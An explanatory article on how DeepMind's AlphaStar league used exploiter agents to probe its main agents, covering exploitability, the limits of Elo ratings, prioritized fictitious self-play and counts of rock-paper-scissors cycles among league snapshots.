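# Exploiter agents and human upsets against AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

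## Self-play, ratings and what it means for a weaker player to win

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are AI systems that learned to play commercial video games at the level of the best humans, largely by playing against versions of themselves. DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2. Both systems peaked in 2019 and have long been retired. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five trained from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, and beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the final AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players on the European server.

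During its own training process, AlphaStar lost to agents that DeepMind had trained to beat it, and OpenAI Five lost to a small number of human teams when OpenAI opened it to the public. These look like wins by weaker players, but whether they are depends on how one measures strength. The usual measure, a rating, can be badly wrong in such cases.

### The two games

In its standard competitive form, StarCraft II is a game between two players. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and spends them on buildings, soldiers and research. Both sides act at once, and a game lasts roughly ten minutes. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each side sees only what its own units can see, so players have to commit to an army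 before they know what the opponent is building. Scouting reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. For example, a player who has built nothing that can shoot at aircraft is in serious trouble if the opponent attacks with them.

Dota 2 has two teams of five players. Each player controls a single hero, a character with its own abilities, and the teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Defensive towers line the lanes, and small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly march down them. Heroes earn gold, partly by killing creeps, and buy items that make them stronger. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the ancient, a structure inside the other team's base. Here too, each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five played a reduced version, with 17 of the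 117 heroes and without a few items. Five copies of one network controlled its five heroes, so each team can count as one player for the purposes of theory.

### Self-play and best responses

A policy is a trained network's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making the actions that led to wins more likely. This requires far more opponents than human experts could supply. Self-play provides them by having the system play against itself or against snapshots, which are saved copies whose parameters no longer change.

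In its simplest form, self-play repeatedly trains a new agent to beat the current one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this assumes an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds when players can be ranked by skill so that the better player wins, but it fails in rock-paper-scissors. There, an agent that always plays rock is replaced by one that always plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each agent beats the last without any overall improvement. Results like these, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are called non-transitive. The same paper proves that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, can be split mathematically into a transitive part, which follows a skill ranking, and a cyclic part, in which wins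 against some opponents exactly offset losses against others, and most games have both.

The successor in that loop is an attempt at a best response, the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, not just to its latest move. If the record begins with one rock, the best response is paper. Against a record of one rock and one paper, paper is still the best choice, since it beats the first and ties with the second. Scissors becomes the best choice only once paper dominates the record, which still includes the rock. Over a long run, the averages drift towards one third each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes fictitious self-play, which extends this idea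 to games with many steps. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response because nobody can calculate the exact one.

Playing rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. In an even contest, that value is half the points. An equilibrium strategy does not necessarily exploit bad opponents, and the equal mixture only breaks even against someone who plays rock every time. A specialist, by contrast, can be very good at beating particular opponents while being easy for others to beat.

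Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player games of this kind, but the theorem applies to the average of all past strategies. Berner and colleagues describe their method for OpenAI Five as similar in spirit, except that they used the latest policy instead of the average. OpenAI Five played against its newest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. AlphaStar extended fictitious self-play by training in a league, a pool of learning agents and their snapshots. Neither system came with a proof that no opponent could exploit it.

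### Exploitability

The measure of how badly an opponent could take a policy apart is its exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build it from the following quantity:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $b(\pi)$ is the best response to it, $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the average score of $\pi$ against that response, and $v^{*}$ is the score that perfect play would guarantee. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $v^{*}$ is one half in an even contest, and exploitability is the best responder's win rate minus one half. It runs from 0, for a policy that nobody can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for a policy that some opponent always beats.

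In a large game, nobody can compute $b(\pi)$. Two-player no-limit poker has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and AlphaStar faced about $10^{26}$ possible actions at every step. But one can search for an opponent that wins often. If it wins 70% of games, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.2, and a better opponent could raise that lower bound. The search can be automated by freezing the policy, treating it as part of the environment, and training a second agent to beat it. Exploiter agents do essentially this. A human who plays the same bot all weekend does too, but more slowly and with much less data.

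A strong chess program that always loses to one clever line of play gets the maximum exploitability score, 0.5, and so does a program that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest considering how hard the exploit is to learn. They trained attackers against their own reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games. In Go, the attacker found a highly effective exploit however much search the victim used, but needed far longer when the victim searched more. The attacker steered the game to a final position that the software scored as a win for the attacker, whereas human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to AlphaZero.

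In chess the attacker beat a version of the victim from early in training but failed against later ones. The researchers attribute this to the attacker never winning a game by accident, which left it nothing to learn from. The later versions may still have been exploitable, because a failed attack, unlike a successful one, is mostly evidence about the attacker.

### What a rating predicts

A rating compresses a player's results into one number, from which one can predict future results. The best-known system is Elo, after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give its prediction as

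$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings. Only the difference matters. After each game the loser hands points to the winner, more of them if the result was a surprise. With a step size of 16, a favourite with a 90% chance gains 1.6 points for winning and gives up 14.4 for losing. StarCraft II's matchmaking rating (MMR) and the TrueSkill system that OpenAI used rest on the same idea with different scales. A predicted win rate of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 241 points in Elo, about 480 in MMR, and about 8.3 in OpenAI's version of TrueSkill.

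Suppose two players, A and B, face the same pool of opponents, all rated zero. A wins 90% of its games against the pool, which gives it a rating of 382, and B wins 50%, which gives it a rating of zero. The model therefore predicts that A would beat B 90% of the time, although the two have never met. But suppose A's policy misplays one situation that the pool never creates, and B has learned a plan that creates it. B can then beat A in 70% of games while still winning only half its games against the pool.

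The prediction is wrong by 60 percentage points, and feeding the missing games into the system does not repair it. The fitted ratings depend on which games are in the data:

| Games in the data | A's rating (pool = 0) | B's rating | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each play the pool, never each other | 382 | 0 | 90% |
| All three pairings, equally often | 147 | 147 | 50% |
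| A plays the pool and B; B never plays the pool | 382 | 529 | 30% |
| B plays the pool and A; A never plays the pool | −147 | 0 | 30% |

The win probabilities are the same in every row. When all three pairings are played equally often, A and B get the same rating, and the model wrongly predicts that each beats the pool 70% of the time. In the last row, A is rated below the pool, even though it beats the pool 90% of the time. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that Elo settles towards a single set of ratings as long as the pairings stay fixed and connect all the players. It also proves that if the true win rates do not fit the model, at least two ways of pairing the players always lead to different final ratings.

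The exact condition for Elo ratings to fit, which Balduzzi and colleagues derive in the 2018 paper, is stricter than the absence of cycles. For any three players, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must sum to zero, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. There is no cycle, but an Elo model based on the first two results would predict that A beats C only about 57% of the time.

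Cycles have also been measured among Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Zen with two reduced versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using only its position-evaluating network and one using only its move-choosing network. The position-evaluating version beat the move-choosing version in 70% of games, the move-choosing version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the position-evaluating version in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

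How much of this to expect depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats chess and Go as mostly transitive and StarCraft II as highly non-transitive, though the three Go programs show that Go has exceptions. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that real games have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level, so cycles are common at middle skill levels and become rarer near the highest. They prove that any game in which players can pass each other enough information before the outcome is fixed contains enormously long cycles, and StarCraft and Dota easily meet that condition. The thinning near the highest skill levels is a hypothesis, which they support with experiments on nine games.

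If the hypothesis is right, few weaker players should be able to beat a system close to perfect play. In the idealised model, none can, because skill comes in strict layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. An upset by a much weaker player would then be evidence that the system was further from perfect play than its rating suggested. The paper mentions AlphaStar's exploiters and the exploits that humans found in OpenAI Five, and argues that cycles may cause more problems for learning algorithms than for people.

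### Three questions for every upset

Each case raises three questions: was the winner weaker overall by some measure independent of the match, did it win reliably, and did it keep winning once the loser could train against it?

A player is weaker overall if it wins less often than the other player against a common set of opponents, so the comparison depends on which opponents are in the set. Balduzzi and colleagues note that one can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. In the worked example, if copies of A made up half the pool, B's average would rise from 50% to 60% and A's would fall from 90% to 70%, with no change in how anybody plays. The same caution applies to ratings from inside AlphaStar's league, which contained many snapshots of its own main agents, the ones DeepMind meant to be strong against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues also observe in the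 2019 paper that an agent that looks dominated may always turn out to belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock looks useless to someone who has seen only rock and paper.

A player with less hardware or training is not necessarily the weaker player, though popular accounts of upsets tend to confuse the two. During the ten months of OpenAI Five's training, OpenAI repeatedly changed the game version, the code and the network. It then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final environment and network design from the start. Rerun used about 20% of the computation that OpenAI Five had used, and won over 98% of games against it. Berner and colleagues found that Rerun had reached a higher level of skill, helped by a settled design that the first run never had, so it was the stronger player despite using fewer resources. Similarly, a human professional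 has played a tiny fraction of the games used to train AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, which makes the professional a more efficient learner but does not make them the weaker player.

A player with a 10% chance of winning each game has a 65% chance of winning at least one game in ten, so a single win is weak evidence that the player can win reliably. If two players are equally strong, each has about a 17% chance of winning at least seven games out of ten, but only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of winning at least 70 out of 100. If a thousand challengers each play the champion once with a 1% chance of winning, about ten will win, and those ten are the ones people hear about. Repeated wins by the same player with the same plan are much better evidence, provided that one also counts the failed attempts.

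The last question is whether the winner found a weakness in one snapshot or has an advantage that survives a response. A snapshot does not learn, so a plan that beats it keeps working for as long as the snapshot is in use, whereas a human who remembered the defeat would adapt. If the loser can train against the winner, it may fix the weakness and stay as strong against other opponents. It may also fix the weakness by giving up something that beat other opponents, in which case it has only moved to another point in the cycle. Distinguishing these outcomes requires games after the retraining, against both the old exploiter and all the other opponents.

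Tests of strength often do not, by design, measure how exploitable an agent is. AlphaStar played on the public ladder under anonymous accounts, and its opponents did not know whom they faced. Vinyals and colleagues say that results under these conditions estimate its strength against a roughly stationary field of players but do not directly measure how far players could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

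## How AlphaStar's exploiter agents were trained

DeepMind searched for opponents that could exploit AlphaStar during training, while the system could still learn from its defeats. Nine of the twelve agents in its 2019 training run were exploiters, whose only purpose was to find strategies that beat other agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, an October 2019 blog post, compares them to practice partners. A StarCraft player who wants to improve can ask a friend to try one strategy again and again. The friend is useful if the strategy exposes a flaw in the player's game, even if it would do badly against anyone else.

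DeepMind had found that fictitious self-play alone did not produce strong agents. One reason is that some strategies are easier to improve than others. Suppose an agent has learned from human games to fight with three Protoss units: Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals. If its play with Stalkers improves fastest, the agent builds more Stalkers and gets less practice with the other units, which makes them even less effective by comparison. Eventually no agent in the training pool uses Void Rays competently, so the agent gets no practice against them either. An exploiter that learns to use Void Rays well gives the agent that practice again.

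### Forerunners of the league

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, a general method for growing a pool of opponents. It starts with a few policies, plays them against each other, and records the win rates in a table. It then calculates an equilibrium mixture of these policies, uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to that mixture, adds the new policy to the pool, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the method adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, no new policy can beat the equal mixture, and the process stops. Vinyals and colleagues cite this method as related work and say their league differs in setting particular targets for its best responses.

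DeepMind's first league was simpler than the one in the *Nature* paper. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes a 14-day run on one map with one race, Protoss. Each agent used 16 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. At each iteration, the system froze the existing competitors and branched new ones from them. Each agent had its own objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a specific competitor, while another had to beat a range of competitors and build more of a particular unit. Risky early attacks did well at first but later gave way to other strategies, including some that built a stronger economy.

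An agent with the objective of beating one competitor is effectively an exploiter, but the January league did not assign agents fixed roles. It also had no single final agent, and DeepMind drew the agents for its exhibition matches from an equilibrium mixture of the league's competitors.

By October DeepMind had replaced the individual objectives with three standard roles, extended training to all three races, and automated the league. The new league started only from agents that had learned from human games, with no agents from earlier experiments. Each agent now trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. DeepMind also restricted the agents to a camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and tested one network per race instead of a mixture.

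### A start from human games

All twelve agents started as networks trained to imitate human players. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network per race to predict the player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players with a matchmaking rating above 6,200. This raised the win rate against the game's built-in elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. On the public ladder, the supervised agents ranked above 84% of human players on average.

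Exploiters depend heavily on starting from the supervised agents. An agent that has only learned to fight on the ground will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, because it uses them badly, so trial and error steers it away from them. To find a working air strategy by chance, it would have to perform a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. The supervised agents could already build every unit in the game, so an exploiter could take a crude version of an unusual strategy and improve it.

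Reinforcement learning then gave each agent a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It also penalised agents for choosing actions with probabilities that differed from those of the supervised agent. For main agents, the system also drew a summary of a human game, which Vinyals and colleagues call *z*, listing the first 20 buildings and units the player made and everything else the player used. The main agent could earn extra reward for following that plan, and each type of extra reward was active a quarter of the time. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, their paper on a reimplementation of AlphaStar at the Chinese company Tencent, note that AlphaStar's exploiters did not use *z*. Unlike a main agent, which has to keep many openings in its repertoire, an exploiter needs only one that works.

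Liu (2021) objects in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that the penalty and the extra reward both keep the agents close to human play and discourage them from exploring new tactics. The objection is partly valid for exploiters even without *z*, because the penalty made exploits that resemble human play easier to find than others. If the exploiters had found nothing, that would therefore have been weak evidence that no strange strategy could work. But Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to good performance, and an exploiter learning StarCraft from scratch would probably have found very little in the time it had.

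### Three roles

For each race, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The roles differed mainly in which opponents the agent played, when the system saved a snapshot of it, and whether the system then reset the agent's parameters to those of the supervised agent.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When the system saved a snapshot | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
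| Main agent | 3 | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all snapshots, 15% PFSP against forgotten main-agent snapshots and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Training continued without a reset |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against their older snapshots while it is losing badly | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | Always a reset |
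| League exploiter | 6 | PFSP against all snapshots | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | A reset with 25% probability |

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) is a rule for choosing among past opponents based on how often the learner beats them. A step is one decision by the agent.

Self-play for a main agent means playing the newest main agents of all three races. The 15% share of games tests whether it has forgotten how to beat earlier opponents. A forgotten snapshot is an older main agent that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten snapshots or past main exploiters that are still dangerous, those games also go to self-play, which then makes up half of all games. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the three roles, checks for dangerous exploiters first and then for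 forgotten snapshots.

A main exploiter has a harder start, because a freshly reset agent will lose almost every game against a main agent that has trained for weeks. This leaves it hardly any wins to learn from, the same difficulty that Timbers and colleagues blamed for their failed attack on a chess program. In the detailed methods of Vinyals and colleagues, a main exploiter plays half of its games against older snapshots of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level, while its chance of winning is below 20%. Their summary leaves out these easier games and describes main exploiters as playing only the current main agents. As the exploiter improves, it faces newer snapshots, and eventually only the current main agents. The main agents keep learning in the meantime, so the exploiter's strategy has to work against them as they change.

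League exploiters look for what Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots, strategies that no player in the league can beat. For example, if every agent in the league had stopped building units that can shoot at aircraft, an air attack would beat all of them. No main exploiter trains against the league exploiters, so a league exploiter can have serious weaknesses in its own play.

Each agent's learning system processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, a main exploiter reached its step limit in about 22 hours and a league exploiter in about 11. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset at each save, so it lasted four saves on average, or about two days, although one in ten would go eight saves without a reset. Han and colleagues arrive at similar figures of about 24 hours for a main exploiter and two days for a league exploiter.

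Both kinds of exploiter entered the league when their time ran out, whether or not they had succeeded. They probably ran out of time often. At the stated speed, the time limits alone would have produced about 1,000 snapshots in 44 days, and the league ended with almost 900. If exploiters had regularly passed the 70% test early, the league should have had more than 1,000. This estimate is rough, since interruptions in training could hide a fair number of early successes.

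### How PFSP chooses opponents

Because ordinary fictitious self-play treats all past policies equally, an agent in a league with hundreds of snapshots would spend much of its time on opponents that it already beats almost every time. PFSP instead has agent $A$ play snapshot $B$, from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, with probability

$$\frac{f\big(P(A \text{ beats } B)\big)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\big(P(A \text{ beats } C)\big)}$$

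The function $f$ turns a win rate into a weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to one. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is the learner's win rate against the candidate, and $p$ is a positive number that controls how strongly $f_{\text{hard}}$ favours difficult opponents. DI-engine squares the term, which corresponds to $p = 2$. With that value and three candidates, the choice works out as follows:

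| Learner's win rate | Weight under $f_{\text{hard}}$ | Share of games | Weight under $f_{\text{var}}$ | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The default is $f_{\text{hard}}$, which concentrates on the opponents that beat the learner most often. With $p = 1$ the shares would be less skewed, at 7%, 33% and 60%. An opponent that the learner always beats gets no games. However, $f_{\text{hard}}$ can waste games on opponents so strong that the learner almost never wins and so learns little. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}$, favours opponents near the learner's level and gives no games to an opponent that always wins. DeepMind used $f_{\text{var}}$ for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

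The difference between PFSP and uniform sampling is largest when one rare strategy beats an otherwise strong agent. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 snapshots but only 10% against a single exploiter. Its average win rate is about 94%, and learning to beat the exploiter as often as it beats the others would raise that average by less than one percentage point, so training for a high average would do little to correct the weakness. The agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games under uniform sampling, but in about 77% of its PFSP games with $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $p = 2$.

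Once the main agent wins half its games against the exploiter, that share falls to about 50%, and once it wins 95%, the share is back to 1%. Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's result against the opponent it does worst against, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result. Using $f_{\text{hard}}$ comes closer to making the agent hard to exploit, but only by strategies that some agent in the league already plays. PFSP only selects among existing opponents, so the league relies on exploiters to find new strategies.

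### Why exploiters start over

Resetting a main exploiter keeps it from refining an old attack or becoming a second main agent. Suppose it finds an early attack that works, and the main agent learns to stop it. If the exploiter kept training from a policy tuned for that attack, the easiest improvement would often be a slightly better version of the same attack. Or it might learn to cope with each new defence and gradually develop strengths and blind spots similar to the main agent's. After a reset, the exploiter returns to a policy with a wide range of human strategies and faces a main agent that can already handle the last attack, so a different strategy may be the quickest way to win.

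The time limit also keeps exploiters specialised. A main exploiter has less than a day to get from the level of a good amateur to beating agents that have trained for up to six weeks. It doesn't have time to learn everything those agents can do, and its reward doesn't require it to, because only its results against the main agents count. If its attack leaves its own base open to a counterattack that the main agents never try, its reward doesn't fall.

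League exploiters train against the whole league. They usually keep their parameters after a save, so they can develop a strategy over several periods. To pass the early test, they have to beat every kind of snapshot in the pool, including other exploiters, but they don't have to face an agent trained specifically to beat them.

Resets make the exploiters' declining results late in training harder to interpret. Each new main exploiter has the same starting point and the same maximum number of training steps as its predecessors, while the main agents keep getting stronger. A late exploiter that fails may have failed because the main agent has few weaknesses left, or because a day was too short to become good enough to exploit them.

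### From an exploit to a stronger main agent

The agents do not share parameters after training starts, so a main agent can learn about a new exploit only through games. Each agent learns from its own set of matches, and a main agent's opponents are saved snapshots and other main agents. The main agent therefore does not learn directly from the games in which an exploiter practises against it. It first trains against a new exploit after the system has saved a snapshot of the exploiter, which can be most of a day after the exploiter began developing that exploit.

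A central coordinator keeps a table of estimated win rates between the learning agents and the snapshots, and updates it from training matches and extra games played for this purpose. If a main agent does badly against the new snapshot, $f_{\text{hard}}$ makes that snapshot a frequent opponent. In the example with 100 snapshots, the exploiter would get about 38% of all the main agent's games from the 50% PFSP share alone. A main exploiter could also get up to the full 15% that DeepMind reserved for forgotten snapshots and past main exploiters, for a total of more than half of all games.

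Once a snapshot of an exploiter is in the league, the main agent can practise against its strategy until it finds a defence. The snapshot cannot adapt, though another exploiter may later find a variation of the strategy. Because the snapshot stays in the league, the main agent's win rate against it drops if the main agent forgets the defence, and the two are then matched more often again. The main agent must also keep beating the rest of the league and practise a range of human openings, so it is less likely to create a new weakness while fixing an old one.

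### Equal hardware

The exploiters had the same network design as the main agents, with 139 million parameters, of which 55 million are needed to play. Each of the twelve agents also had its own copy of the same training system, which ran 16,000 games at once. Half of its 32 TPUs chose actions in those games and the other half updated the network. Han and colleagues calculate that the whole league used 3,072 TPU cores and about 50,000 ordinary processor cores, and ran 192,000 games at once. DeepMind used three quarters of this computing power for exploiters.

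During training, each agent's value function, which predicts who will win, also received the opponent's observations, information no player has in a real match. This made the predictions more accurate and the learning more stable, but the policy itself received only its own side's observations. Main agents and exploiters both had this help, so it gave neither an advantage in resources. A main exploiter lacked accumulated training but had a much narrower task.

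Tencent's experience suggests that the equal hardware was essential. Han and colleagues built a smaller version of AlphaStar's league for Zerg alone, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. With DeepMind's step counts, a single exploiter period would have taken more than ten days, which would have left too few exploiters in the league. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with a main agent that never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on. In several attempts the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little, and add that using one race left fewer strategies to discover. AlphaStar could reset its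 exploiters every day or two because they had enough hardware to become strong again before the next reset.

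## How the exploiters fared against AlphaStar's main agents

By DeepMind's published measures, AlphaStar's exploiters were weaker overall than its main agents, and newer main agents consistently beat older exploiters. The evidence comes from a round-robin tournament among the league's snapshots. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, count 888 of them, and Vinyals and colleagues used about 130 million full games to analyse the league. If DeepMind spread those games evenly, each pair of snapshots met about 330 times, enough to tell a 70% win rate from an even match with near certainty. Much less is public about how often an exploiter beat the main agents it was training against at the time.

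### Ratings within the league

Vinyals and colleagues plot a training Elo for every snapshot over the 44 days. Each rating is based on results against the whole league and the game's built-in elite bot, whose rating they set to zero. The main agents of all three races improved steadily. The exploiters appear as points on the same graph, without averages or final values, so how far a typical exploiter was behind the main agents has not been published.

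Omidshafiei and colleagues grouped the 888 snapshots by the pattern of their wins and losses. Three clusters held agents from the start of training, which were generally the weakest. A fourth consisted mainly of specialised exploiters. The last two contained mostly league exploiters and main agents, and the main agents were generally stronger. After removing the three weakest clusters and repeating the analysis, the researchers found a series of progressively stronger agents and one outlier that clearly beat several of the remaining clusters. They do not say what role the outlier had.

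The main exploiters' ratings fell as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. That is plausible, but the ratings measure results against the whole league, which main exploiters are not trained to beat. A late exploiter could have a low rating because it failed, or because it found a narrow attack that beat the current main agents and few other agents. Telling these apart would require each exploiter's win rate against the main agents from the same point in training, which the *Nature* paper shows only as colours in a figure of the Protoss games.

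### Successes and timeouts

Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many exploiter snapshots entered the league because they passed the 70% test and how many because they reached the time limit. This is the most serious gap in the record, since a snapshot labeled "main exploiter" may never have exploited anything.

The size of the league suggested that early successes were uncommon, and the exploiters' share of it is consistent with this. A main agent's 40th snapshot dates from day 20, which implies about two saves a day, or roughly 264 for the three main agents over the whole run. That leaves about 624 exploiter snapshots, slightly fewer than the 660 or so that the time limits alone would have produced at the same speed.

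A main exploiter that ran out of time could still have found excellent exploits against some of the main agents. One that won 95% of its games against the Zerg main agent and 90% against the Terran one would still time out if it won only 60% against the Protoss one, because it had to reach 70% against all three.

### What the exploits looked like

DeepMind has described very few individual exploits. The clearest example is a defence that a main agent learned. StarCraft players often wall off the entrance to their base with buildings, leaving a small gap so that their own units can get out. In the interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional player who worked with DeepMind, showed a match in which AlphaStar plugged such a gap with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in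 general and "especially" to the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably sneak through an imperfect wall.

The exploit Vinyals had in mind requires only an opponent that sometimes leaves the gap in its wall open, not a better economy or a larger army. An agent that did this in one game out of five might lose few games because of it against opponents that never checked, but an exploiter could learn to check every time. However, the example is an explanation after the fact. Vinyals did not describe a particular exploiter that won this way, and nobody has published a comparison with the walls of an agent trained without exploiters.

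Vinyals and colleagues also counted how many of each of 17 Protoss units the agents built over the course of training. The exploiters moved rapidly between different combinations of units, while the main agents did not. One would expect this, since the exploiters repeatedly returned to a policy with a wide range of human strategies. The counts are good evidence that the exploiters were varied opponents for the main agents, but they don't show which combinations won.

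### Three million cycles

AlphaStar's payoff matrix records how often each player beats each other player. In the Protoss part of the matrix, the main agents nearly form a simple ranking, with recent snapshots consistently beating both older main agents and exploiters. The exploiters' games against one another do not follow a ranking. Vinyals and colleagues define a rock-paper-scissors cycle as three players who each beat the next in at least 70% of games. Across the full matrix, they count about 3,000,000 cycles that include at least one exploiter and about 200 that include only main agents.

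The raw ratio is 15,000 to 1, but it greatly exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of agent. A cycle needs three snapshots, and the league had far more ways to choose three snapshots with an exploiter among them than without one. With 264 main-agent snapshots out of 888, the comparison looks like this:

| Three snapshots | Possible combinations | Cycles | Cycles per million combinations |
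|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exploiter | 113 million | about 3,000,000 | about 26,500 |
| Main agents only | 3.0 million | about 200 | about 66 |

After this correction, cycles are about 400 times as common when an exploiter is involved. This figure assumes 264 main-agent snapshots, which is an estimate. The ratio would be about 300 with 240 snapshots and about 500 with 285. Neither counting alone nor sampling error in the individual win rates can explain a difference this large.

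The exploiters made cycles much more common, but even with them, fewer than 3% of sets of three snapshots form a cycle that meets the 70% win-rate requirement. If a coin toss had decided which player dominated each pairing, 25% of the sets would have been cyclic. The count excludes weaker cycles, such as those with win rates of 60%.

The figure of 3,000,000 cycles is also weak evidence of upsets of strong main agents. About a third of the combinations in the first row consist of three exploiters, and fewer than a fifth contain two main agents. Vinyals and colleagues do not break the cycles down by agent type or by the date of the main agents involved. Many of the cycles may consist of three exploiters that beat one another, or of two exploiters and an early main agent.

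The groups differed in how they were trained as well as in the number of snapshots. The main-agent snapshots came from just three agents, which never reset and which trained specifically to beat their predecessors. If that training worked, they would form few cycles even in a very cyclic game. The exploiters restarted repeatedly and had much narrower targets. The low number for main agents is therefore evidence that their training did not go in circles, but not that strong StarCraft strategies rarely form cycles.

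The league's Nash equilibrium supports the same conclusion about training. At each point in the run, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the mixture of players that the rest of the league could exploit least. Most of the weight went to recent snapshots. Snapshot 40, for instance, stayed in the mixture for five days after its creation, until newer agents completely dominated it. But this calculation only accounts for exploits that some agent in the league had already found.

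### How far a ranking describes the league

The disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues used in their 2019 paper as a model of a purely cyclic game, helps explain how millions of cycles can exist in a league that mostly follows a ranking. It gives each player two numbers instead of one, so that every player is a point on a plane. In the version used by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, the chance of winning is

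$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two numbers and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. If three players sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, each beats the next about 70% of the time. Each also wins exactly half its games against the other two combined, so a rating system would rate them equally.

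If every player has the same positive $v$, the formula reduces to an ordinary Elo model in which $u$ is the rating. More generally, Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from the borderline case, the game is fully cyclic if the players surround the origin and fully transitive if they all lie to one side of it. In the transitive case, $u/v$ measures a player's strength and $v$ measures consistency. A player with a high $v$ more reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones.

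They also prove that any table of win rates, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. The largest component indicates whether the game is mainly transitive or cyclic. For AlphaStar's league, the largest component was transitive. The smaller components can still contain many cycles, which is consistent with the 3,000,000 counted.

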